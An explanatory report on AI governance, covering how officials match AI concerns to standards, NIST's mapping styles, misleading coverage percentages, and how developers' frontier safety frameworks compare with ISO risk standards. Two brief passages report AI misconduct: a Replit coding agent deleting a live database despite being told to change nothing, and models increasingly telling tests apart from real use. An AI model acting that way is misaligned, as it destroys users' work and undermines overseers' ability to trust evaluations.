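# Matching AI Safety Concerns to Standards, Guidance and Review Bodies

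## The concerns, the documents and the bodies involved

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, official advice and review arrangements that governments and companies use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. When a new worry about AI comes up, officials usually look for a document or committee that already deals with something similar, such as an information-security standard for a stolen model or an ethics board for a risky experiment, and declare that it covers the new case as well. They are sometimes right, but checking requires knowing both the worry and the document fairly well.

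### Four concerns

Much of the recent worry is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers train these models by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Very large training runs cause concern because more computation tends to produce a more capable model, and the developer can find out what the model can do only by testing it, which is not always conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research for governments, states that several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

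Theft of a model's weights is a separate concern. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and share it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A leak has the same effect. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan.

Another concern is liability, or who pays when an AI system does harm. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline refused him the money and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay. That was an easy case, with one company and a few hundred dollars at stake. It is much less clear who should pay if one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a hospital uses it.

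Finally, some systems act without human approval. An AI agent uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, and its user may approve few or none of them. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database for one of investor Jason Lemkin's projects, although he had told it to change nothing. The same concern is more serious with weapons, because a machine could select and attack a target without a person deciding to strike.

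### Laws, standards, guidance and review bodies

A law binds everyone in its scope, and the state can punish those who break it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring.

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or methods for common and repeated use. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract makes it binding. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the first standard published in support of the AI Act. This standard covers how companies that provide AI systems should manage quality.

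Guidance is official or expert advice on how to do something, and nobody can earn a certificate for following it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and will take comments until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much a model's help raises a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

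A review body is a group with a mandate to examine a project, product or model and to approve it, report on it or stop it. One such body is CAISSI, a centre inside NIST. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating AI systems for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the centre's tasks. The centre's agreements with developers are voluntary.

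The centre's name and the "SI" in the title of the NIST draft come from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and that the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the change applies to new documents other than statutes, leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts as they were, and includes everything that the statutory definition of AI already covered. An ordinary prediction program therefore counts as super intelligence. Wiley also warns that federal vocabulary may now diverge from that of international standards and state laws, which matters to anyone comparing documents. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI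 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MacKenzie describes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### What a standard can be about

A bicycle helmet illustrates the difference between three kinds of standard. A management-system standard covers how the helmet factory is run, including who is responsible, what records are kept and how mistakes are corrected. A product standard sets how much shock the helmet must absorb. A test method specifies the height from which a laboratory drops the helmet and the surface it lands on, so that two laboratories get the same result. People often cause a good deal of confusion by saying "there is a standard for that" without saying which kind they mean.

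EN 18286 is a management-system standard. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and a company could do all of this well and still build a dangerous model. Product standards for AI would set requirements for the system itself. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission lists ten areas in which it has requested standards. Several of these apply to the system itself, including robustness, accuracy, cybersecurity and logging. For test methods, the NIST draft on uplift covers the right subject but is only guidance.

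In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist its officials use to judge a finished standard. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources, tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Yet the first standard to come through was the one on management, partly because Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system. Committees probably also find it easier to agree that a company must keep records than to agree how robust a model must be.

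### Who writes standards, and how long they take

The two best-known international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national bodies, and they run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 adopts international standards where it can and writes its own to support EU law. NIST, a government agency, publishes voluntary guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. Industry also has its own groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes shared views on testing and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023.

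CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, although the Commission pays for part of their work and sends observers. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21, but they do not vote or draft. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee and that outsiders cannot see who sits on it. The Commission answered that industry's role is central because the work needs its expertise, and it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence because a count of heads does not measure influence, an "independent" may be a consultant with clients, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without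 finding maladministration, but two days later published a request for more openness, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

ISO's procedure shows why standards are slow to produce. When someone proposes a new standard, the national bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on the proposal. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must promise support and name experts. Those experts form a working group and write drafts until they agree on one. The committee then comments on the draft, which may take several rounds. In the enquiry stage that follows, all of ISO's member bodies have three months to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. It then goes to a final two-month yes-or-no vote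 with the same thresholds before publication, though committees can often skip this vote.

The ballots alone take eight months if each happens once. The rest of the time goes into reaching agreement. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a course for committee members from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge, allows 24 months to reach the enquiry draft and up to 36 to reach publication. An older ISO planning sheet also gives three years as the default, and two years for an accelerated track. For comparison, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a shorter gap than a single enquiry ballot.

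Europe's experience with the AI Act fits the three-year figure. The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. By October 2025 the work was so late that the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus, which is a standard's main advantage over a document written by a single ministry. EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026. By then legislators had stopped waiting for the standards. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, they named the delayed standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than expected.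 The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The most direct way to make a standard compulsory is for legislators to cite it in a law. American states do this with the National Electrical Code. A private association writes the code, and electricians must follow it in states that have adopted it.

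The EU prefers a softer method, the presumption of conformity. The AI Act states in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and a harmonised standard, which the Commission requests for this purpose, supplies the technical detail. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, a rule the Commission restated in its request to the standards bodies. A company may comply in another way, but it must then prove that it has done so, whereas if it follows the standard, the authorities must disprove conformity. The presumption took effect for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology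 regulation.

Citation also makes the standard part of EU law, and the Court of Justice held in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such texts. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Even a finished standard does not have this legal status before it is cited.

The presumption is also limited in scope. The standards in preparation cover high-risk systems, whereas large training runs and stolen weights mostly involve general-purpose models. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for those models and describes it as similar in purpose to a standard, but only harmonised standards carry the presumption.

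A standard can matter even where no law mentions it, because a court may treat it as evidence of what reasonable care required.

### Why governments reach for existing documents

An official can cite an existing standard immediately instead of waiting about three years for a new one. Engineers and lawyers in many countries also share the vocabulary of existing standards, and there are already people who know how to check compliance. Certification firms, for example, employ auditors for ISO's management standards on quality and information security. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

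That exception matters, and it has already arisen with AI. ISO and IEC published a management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but the Commission examined it and ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management system requirement. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A company could therefore manage the risk to its own plans well while paying little attention to the people its system might injure.

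The opposing worry is that a poorly fitting document will be mistaken for oversight. Standards bodies have particular trouble with software. Ola Adach of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, makes this point in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The article discusses the Commission's plan to replace the EU's standardisation law and lists "limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies" among the problems behind the reform. A document that fits badly can do more harm than a visible gap, which somebody may try to fill. With ISO/IEC 42001, the Commission had specialists who could compare the two texts and notice the mismatch. A hospital or small ministry that receives a certificate from its supplier usually has nobody to do that, and may well conclude that someone has tested the model.

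## What a mapping says and what it leaves out

A mapping is a statement that an item in one document relates to an item in another. The Commission's specialists were checking a mapping when they compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act. Most people encounter mappings as two-column tables, with the clauses of one standard on the left and their supposed counterparts on the right. Officials often start from such a table to find out whether an existing document deals with a new concern, but the table usually contains less information than it seems to.

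### What NIST means by a mapping

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes the mapping method NIST uses for its cybersecurity and privacy publications. It defines mapping as indicating that one "concept" relates to another. A concept can be a requirement, a recommendation, a safeguard, a technology, a job role or a skill. This definition does not imply that the two concepts are alike, or that a company that has done one has done the other.

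The three complain that many existing mappings don't specify how the two items are related. Their example pairs a standard's "identity governance" control with the account-management control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security safeguards. A reader cannot tell from the pairing alone whether the two are equivalent, one helps to achieve the other, one has to come first, or they merely overlap. Mappers also tend to leave out why they made the mapping and for whom, so users have to guess. Such a mapping saves people a little time by pointing them to the right page, but they still have to read both documents.

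NIST wants mappers to write down some assumptions before they start: who will use the mapping and why, what types of concept it links, in which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it is. Scarfone et al. advise against recording every faint link, because a mapping full of them loses its value. An empty cell can therefore mean that the mapper found no link or left out a weak one, which is why it is important to state how exhaustive the mapping is.

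### Four relationship styles

The NIST method has four styles for describing a relationship. The crosswalk is the weakest and records only that two items are related. It suits a mapper who has little time or only wants to point readers to more information on a topic. It can also serve as a first draft.

The supportive style records whether one item helps to achieve another. A supports B when somebody can apply A, alone or together with other things, to achieve B "in whole or in part". The mapper can also record the reverse (A is supported by B), or label the two items identical (the same words), equivalent (the same meaning in different words), contrary (some elements contradict each other) or unrelated. A link of support can then carry one of three properties:

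- *Example of*: A is one way of achieving B, but people can achieve B without it.
- *Integral to*: A is a component of B, and nobody can achieve B without it.
- *Precedes*: A has to come before B but is not part of it.

Learning to drive illustrates these relationships. Lessons from a driving school are an example of how to learn, since a parent can also teach. Steering is integral to learning to drive, and in many places getting a learner's permit precedes it. Because the definition of support includes the words "in part", even a very small contribution counts.

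The set-theory style treats each item as a set of contents and compares the sets. A is a subset of B if B contains everything in A and more, and a superset if the reverse is true. A and B can also be equal, intersect (they overlap, but each has something the other lacks) or have no relationship. The mapper must also state the basis for the comparison, called the rationale. A syntactic comparison looks at the wording, a semantic one at the meaning, and a functional one at what happens when people carry out the two items.

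The label can change with the rationale. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework each contain an item on managing identities and credentials. The two sentences differ only in the order of a few words and in whether they use "users" or "individuals". They intersect when compared syntactically but are equal when compared semantically, provided that "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents.

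The structural style records only parent-child relationships, such as between a chapter and its sections, usually within one document. It is the most objective of the four styles, but it does not show whether the child is necessary to the parent. It helps little in matching a new concern to an old document.

Deleting the labels from a mapping in one of the richer styles turns it into a crosswalk, but someone who has only the crosswalk has to go back to the texts to recover them.

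NIST also keeps a public catalogue of mappings to its own publications. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) explains that the catalogue accepts crosswalks, supportive mappings and set-theory mappings. NIST checks that each mapping follows the required format and puts it out for public comment, but it does not validate the links themselves when a third party has mapped a document that NIST does not own. Keller and colleagues recommend choosing a mapping with stated relationships over a crosswalk where both exist, and they caution that using the catalogue does not demonstrate compliance.

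### One row of a real crosswalk

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. One of its items, Govern 1.3, is that an organisation should have processes for deciding how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance. A crosswalk on NIST's website lists three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 beside this item: 6.1.1 ("General"), 6.1.2 ("AI risk assessment") and 6.1.3 ("AI risk treatment"). The crosswalk doesn't state how any of these clauses relates to Govern 1.3.

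NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the supplier of this crosswalk, which people usually call NIST's. NIST staff check that a submission reflects the framework accurately and does not advertise anything. NIST says a listing does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the ISO standard rather than the published text.

Restating the row in a stronger style requires reading the clauses. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The labels in the table come from comparing the Indian edition's wording with that of Govern 1.3. They are judgements, and a careful reader could defend different ones.

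| Clause | What the organisation must do | Supportive style | Set-theory style (semantic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1 | Set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and plan how to address risks | Supports Govern 1.3 (precedes) | Intersects with |
| 6.1.2 | Run a repeatable process that estimates risks, compares them with the criteria and ranks them | Supports Govern 1.3 (example of) | Intersects with |
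| 6.1.3 | Choose safeguards, write a plan, and get management to accept the remaining risk | Is supported by Govern 1.3 (example of) | Intersects with |

Clause 6.1.1 has the label "precedes" because an organisation has to know how much risk it will accept before it can match its efforts to that level. The NIST framework treats setting the tolerance as a separate item, Map 1.5, which the crosswalk also links to 6.1.1. Clause 6.1.2 has the label "example of" because ranking risks is one way to decide where effort should go, but a company could also sort its systems into tiers and give the top tier a full review. Clause 6.1.3 is supported by the NIST item rather than supporting it, since deciding how much risk management is needed is one thing that helps an organisation choose safeguards.

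The crosswalk does not show how the three clauses relate to Govern 1.3. None of them equals or contains it, so a company that meets all three has not necessarily met Govern 1.3. One of them depends on Govern 1.3 more than it contributes to it. The clauses also leave out what Govern 1.3 is about, which is fitting the amount of risk management to the risk. The closest ISO text is in the introduction, where organisations "can elect" to apply the requirements in a risk-based way. A company could probably put its spam filter and its diagnostic tool through the same process and still conform. An auditor who cared about Govern 1.3 would ask how the company decided that one process was enough for both.

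Rows also go out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, NIST says it is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. At least one category, on workforce diversity, will presumably change or disappear, and mappings that include it will need correction.

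### Why a coverage percentage misleads

People usually summarise a mapping by reporting the percentage of rows that match. Suppose a chemical plant has to meet a safety code with 100 requirements, and it already holds a certificate that matches 90 of them, such as those on warning signs, visitor logs and training records. The other ten cover pressure valves, gas detectors and the walls of the storage tanks. Engineers attribute 70 per cent of the plant's expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) to failures in those ten.

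The manager can truthfully report 90 per cent coverage, although the matched requirements address only 30 per cent of the expected harm. On average, an unmatched requirement accounts for 7 per cent of the harm, 21 times as much as a matched one, which accounts for a third of 1 per cent. If the matches are only partial, the certificate addresses even less of the harm, for example 15 per cent if it fulfils half of each matched requirement.

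A more accurate measure would sum *w* × *m* over all requirements, where *w* is the share of the total risk that a requirement addresses and *m* is the fraction of the requirement that the existing document fulfils. The usual percentage gives every requirement the same *w* and sets *m* to either 0 or 1. For most AI risks nobody has reliable values of *w*, so listing the unmatched items is better than summarising them in a number.

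A real table shows the same problem on a small scale. ISO/IEC 42005 is a standard for assessing how an AI system affects people and society. In August 2025 the standards committee INCITS/AI compared a draft of it with the 19 categories of the NIST framework. The resulting table, NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, lists at least one matching clause for 11 categories, or 58 per cent. The eight blanks include all four categories under "Manage", the part of the framework about acting on identified risks, and every category that mentions third parties, such as outside suppliers of software and data. An impact assessment is not supposed to do those things, so the blanks are not a fault in the standard. But a buyer who heard only "58 per cent" would not guess that the draft had no matching clauses for acting on risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) itself warns that the framework's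 actions "do not constitute a checklist".

Vendors publish coverage percentages anyway. The Art of Service's *Does ISO/IEC 23894:2023 cover ISO/IEC 42001:2023?* states that companies following ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance standard on AI risk, already cover 49 per cent of ISO/IEC 42001. That figure counts 10 controls marked "already covered" and 28 marked "likely covered", out of 78. Without the likely ones, it falls to 13 per cent. Even that is doubtful, because the page titles control A.10.2 as a staff confidentiality control, while in ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns allocating responsibilities.

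### Why mappings do not chain

If one mapping says that A supports B and another says that B supports C, A may still not support C, because support can be partial. For example, a locked filing cabinet supports a clinic's data-security policy by protecting paper records. The policy supports keeping the clinic's website online because it also requires protection against network attacks, but the cabinet does nothing for the website. The chain would hold if the cabinet achieved the whole policy and the policy achieved the whole aim, but mappers seldom have pairs like that.

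Some relationships carry over when two mappings are chained. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. Likewise, if A is necessary for B, and B is necessary for C, then A is necessary for C, though that does not make A enough for C. Overlap does not carry over. Even where the logic works, Scarfone and colleagues warn that two mappers may have used the same label with different purposes in mind.

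People usually chain mappings through a shared catalogue, but two items that map to the same control don't necessarily match each other. The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue of security safeguards to which its publisher maps many standards. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) lists Govern 1.3 as a subset of control RSK-01, which is about having a risk management programme. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) lists clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 as subsets of RSK-01 too. This doesn't show that the clauses match Govern 1.3, because two subsets of the same set may have nothing in common, as with cats and dogs within the set of animals. All four links have a strength score of 10, the same score that the catalogue gives to a pair it labels equal, but even high scores for the links to RSK-01 don't show how the clauses relate to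 Govern 1.3.

NIST's catalogue has a tool that makes such inferences automatically. Keller and colleagues say its results are neither verified nor authoritative, and are a starting point for a person's own analysis. They add that even when two items are labelled "equal", carrying out one does not imply compliance with the other.

Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, used four methods to work out which of 73 defensive tasks would protect software suppliers against which of 203 known hacking techniques. The first was chaining, which linked the two lists through mappings that other people had already published. They found 125 possible routes from one list to the other, but only 17 had data at every step. The other three methods were asking a language model about each pair, going through an existing list of countermeasures, and reading 106 reports on three major attacks. Together,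 the four methods produced 4,458 different links, of which only 251 were found by three or more methods. Agreement between the methods was 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

This does not show that chaining was the cause, because the methods used very different evidence. Nor does it show that mapping is hopelessly subjective. People can apparently agree about a mapping when they have a precise question and both texts, and they then reject most of the links that looked plausible. For an update in August 2026, two of the researchers independently judged 437 of the remaining links, using the same descriptions. They agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a similar scale. After a colleague settled their disagreements, they kept only 79 of the links.

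Software makes these errors more serious. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes how compliance tools such as Vanta and Drata let a company reuse one piece of evidence for obligations under several frameworks. If the underlying link is only an overlap, the tool may mark a half-finished obligation as done and repeat the mistake in every framework that shares the link. *AspisAI* (2026) proposes accepting links suggested by a language model only if they are consistent with NIST's published references. This check should catch invented clauses, but it cannot supply relationships that are missing from those references.

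### From a worry to a document or a body

NIST's method compares one document with another. Policymakers usually start from a concern instead, such as the theft of a model, and may match it to a committee rather than a document. A concern has no numbered clauses or agreed scope, and comparing texts won't reveal a committee's members or powers. Scarfone and her co-authors acknowledge a related limit. Someone studying the risks of a particular technology can't use their mapping styles to map its components to known threats and countermeasures.

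Even a careful comparison of texts can miss what a policymaker most needs to know. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act hide differences in the documents' legal force, in what they govern (an organisation, a process or a system) and in what they mean by risk. Two clauses might have identical wording even though a company can be punished for ignoring only one of them.

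Five coverage questions can help to judge whether a document or body covers a worry. They are an informal test with no official standing.

1. What triggers the rule?
2. What does it apply to?
3. What does somebody measure?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows from failure?

A mapping can describe a review body as well as a document. For a review body, the trigger is whatever obliges someone to submit a project, and the consequence of failure depends on whether the body can stop the project or only advise.

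Electric bicycles are a simple example. After battery fires killed people in apartment buildings, New York City decided in 2023 to require e-bikes on sale there to meet UL 2849, an existing standard for their electrical systems, including the battery and charger. The rule applies when a bike is sold, leased or rented, so merely owning one does not trigger it. It does not cover where people charge their bikes, and nobody inspects those places. An accredited laboratory checks the design and tests whether the system stays safe under faults such as overcharging. City inspectors check the shops, and a seller who breaks the rule can face a fine.

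The match is therefore good for new bikes but poor for old ones, which may stay in use for years. A trade-in scheme, unlike a stricter edition of UL 2849, would reach the old ones.

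## General risk standards and the developers' own safety frameworks

Officials who want an existing document on dangerous AI capabilities usually turn first to general risk management standards, which banks, hospitals and factories already use. Since 2023, developers of frontier models have also written their own safety frameworks for these capabilities. Each kind of document mostly covers what the other leaves out, and lawmakers in California and Brussels have begun pushing developers to use both.

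### What the general documents ask for

ISO 31000 is the broadest of the standards. It contains only guidelines, which apply to any organisation and any kind of risk, so a bank can use them for bad loans and a city for floods. An organisation that follows them first decides what to examine and how much risk to accept, which ISO calls setting the risk criteria. It then identifies the risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, compares the results with the criteria, and treats the risks that exceed them. Throughout, it consults people, keeps records and reviews whether the process still works.

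ISO/IEC 23894 also consists of guidelines and applies the same process to AI. It lists typical sources of risk, such as a complicated environment, lack of transparency, or technology that is not ready for the job. The committee mostly had single-purpose systems in mind, such as a program that reads X-rays.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is written for committees that draft product safety standards. Like the AI Act, it defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. It ranks safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. At a public swimming pool, for example, shallow water is better than a fence, and a fence is better than a warning sign. For a language model, the closest equivalent to safe design is probably leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A filter that blocks some answers corresponds to a guard, and a usage policy corresponds to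 information for users.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, is the only one of these documents that a company can be certified against. Auditors check that the company has a process for assessing risk, but the company chooses how much risk to accept. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's purpose and whom it may affect), Measure (testing and tracking) and Manage (acting on the results). In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers misuse and monitoring after release.

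General risk standards such as ISO 31000 suit many industries because they explain how to look for risks but leave each organisation to decide which risks it has and what it will tolerate. A developer could therefore conclude that its model might help someone make a pathogen, accept the risk, record its reasons, and still have followed most of ISO 31000 on paper.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

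A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests models, proposed the idea of these frameworks, so it is not a neutral reviewer, but it quotes them at length.

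Most of the developers' frameworks use "if-then" rules, which require safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. In the version METR quotes, Anthropic set one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to protect the weights better and restrict what users could do. OpenAI had a similar threshold, "High", which measured the model's help against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a model at that level, and even during development at the next level, "Critical".

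All twelve companies promised safeguards for released models, some kind of accountability, and a way of updating their safety frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. A developer that tests a model without the tools its users will have is likely to underestimate what it can do.

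The five coverage questions show how much these frameworks depend on the developer. A framework applies to the developer's own models, and the developer's test results trigger its rules. The developer also decides what to measure, does most of the checking, and can rewrite the thresholds. Until recently, a company that broke its framework risked little more than bad publicity. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most such efforts were still voluntary.

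### Where the two kinds of document differ

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51. They also drew on ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, but mostly left out management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. They chose these five frameworks as the most established, without judging them the best. Because they compared documents, a company may do things internally that its framework omits.

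**Criteria.** A company following the standards sets its criteria by deciding how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm and how to treat risks that combine. The frameworks use capability thresholds instead. A threshold such as "Can help a novice make a known weapon" describes an ability, but doesn't specify how many novices would try, how many would succeed or how many people would die. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often don't explicitly link thresholds to likelihood or severity. The companies also seldom explain how they chose their thresholds. Anthropic was among the clearest, since it modelled its levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. Even so, a reader can't tell whether its level 4 for weapons and its level 4 for automated AI research represent the same amount of risk.

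The standards give a procedure for finding risks, whereas the frameworks mostly start from a list. OpenAI listed a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta's conditions were similar but did not include "measurable". Under OpenAI's rule, a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure could stay off the list. But a list has a practical advantage. If it includes biological weapons, somebody at the company has to test for them, while a team working only from ISO 31000 might never think of them.

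The engineering techniques behind the standards are also hard to apply to AI. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a chemical plant part by part and ask what would happen with no flow, more flow or less flow. This requires knowing how each part is designed to behave. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that general-purpose models strain methods developed for bounded, predictable systems.

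Developers rely mainly on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Anthropic and Microsoft start with a limited assessment and run a deeper one if it shows warning signs. In this respect their method is ahead of the general standards, since Guide 51 describes nothing like it. Google gives the model extra software and tools during tests to approximate what users will build with it.

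The frameworks are weaker in how they rely on earlier models. Meta uses comparable models to choose which tests to run, and Anthropic asks whether a new model is notably more capable than earlier ones before deciding on a full assessment. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically working out how the differences might create hazards. The frameworks don't show whether the developers do this, or how they turn a test score into an estimate of likelihood or severity.

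**Evaluation.** In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the analysed risk with the criteria, though the term is easily confused with model evaluation. The frameworks are fairly clear about what follows from this comparison. Meta's, for example, ties each risk level to one of three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Guide 51 calls for the comparison both before and after adding safeguards, to check whether the safeguards were enough. Microsoft's framework includes both comparisons, but this is less common in the others. Several companies send the result to senior managers without saying what information the managers see.

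To treat risks, the frameworks include measures that AI standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 rarely mention, including misuse filters, extra training to make a model refuse harmful requests, and staged release. They seldom explain how the company will carry out these measures or decide that they are sufficient, although OpenAI's was an exception. Microsoft considers whether a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, which is largely a matter of judgement because the two have no common scale.

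The general standards have gaps too. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, while the Microsoft and Anthropic frameworks do. Risk standards also rarely include outside testing, which was part of OpenAI's framework. Partial exceptions include IEC 31010, a companion standard on assessment techniques, which calls for independent review of a risk analysis, and NIST's generative AI profile, which provides for outside assessors in some circumstances. Still, a government that relied only on ISO 31000 for frontier models would miss incident reporting and outside testing, two of the most useful commitments developers have already made.

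### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation shows how a threshold can combine severity with likelihood. US regulators define a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and they expect it to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

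No developer's framework includes a comparable number. xAI and the coding company Magic relied more than the others on numerical test scores, but these scores don't directly measure how often people will be harmed.

The developers can reasonably reply that nobody has the failure data. Aviation regulators worked from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a target of one per ten million flight hours (about 1,142 years) for all the systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which limits each kind of failure to one per billion hours.

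AI has no such records. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and favour events that attract attention. There is no relevant history for a loss of human control over an AI system.

Testing cannot make up for this. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Proving the aviation figure by flying would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer has shown only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If users hold 100 million conversations a day, up to 30,000 of them could still produce a dangerous answer. This also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish the two.

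Aircraft engineers calculate their figure from how often pumps, valves and sensors fail and how those failures combine. They don't get it from test flights either. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, which is probably a greater obstacle than the lack of accidents.

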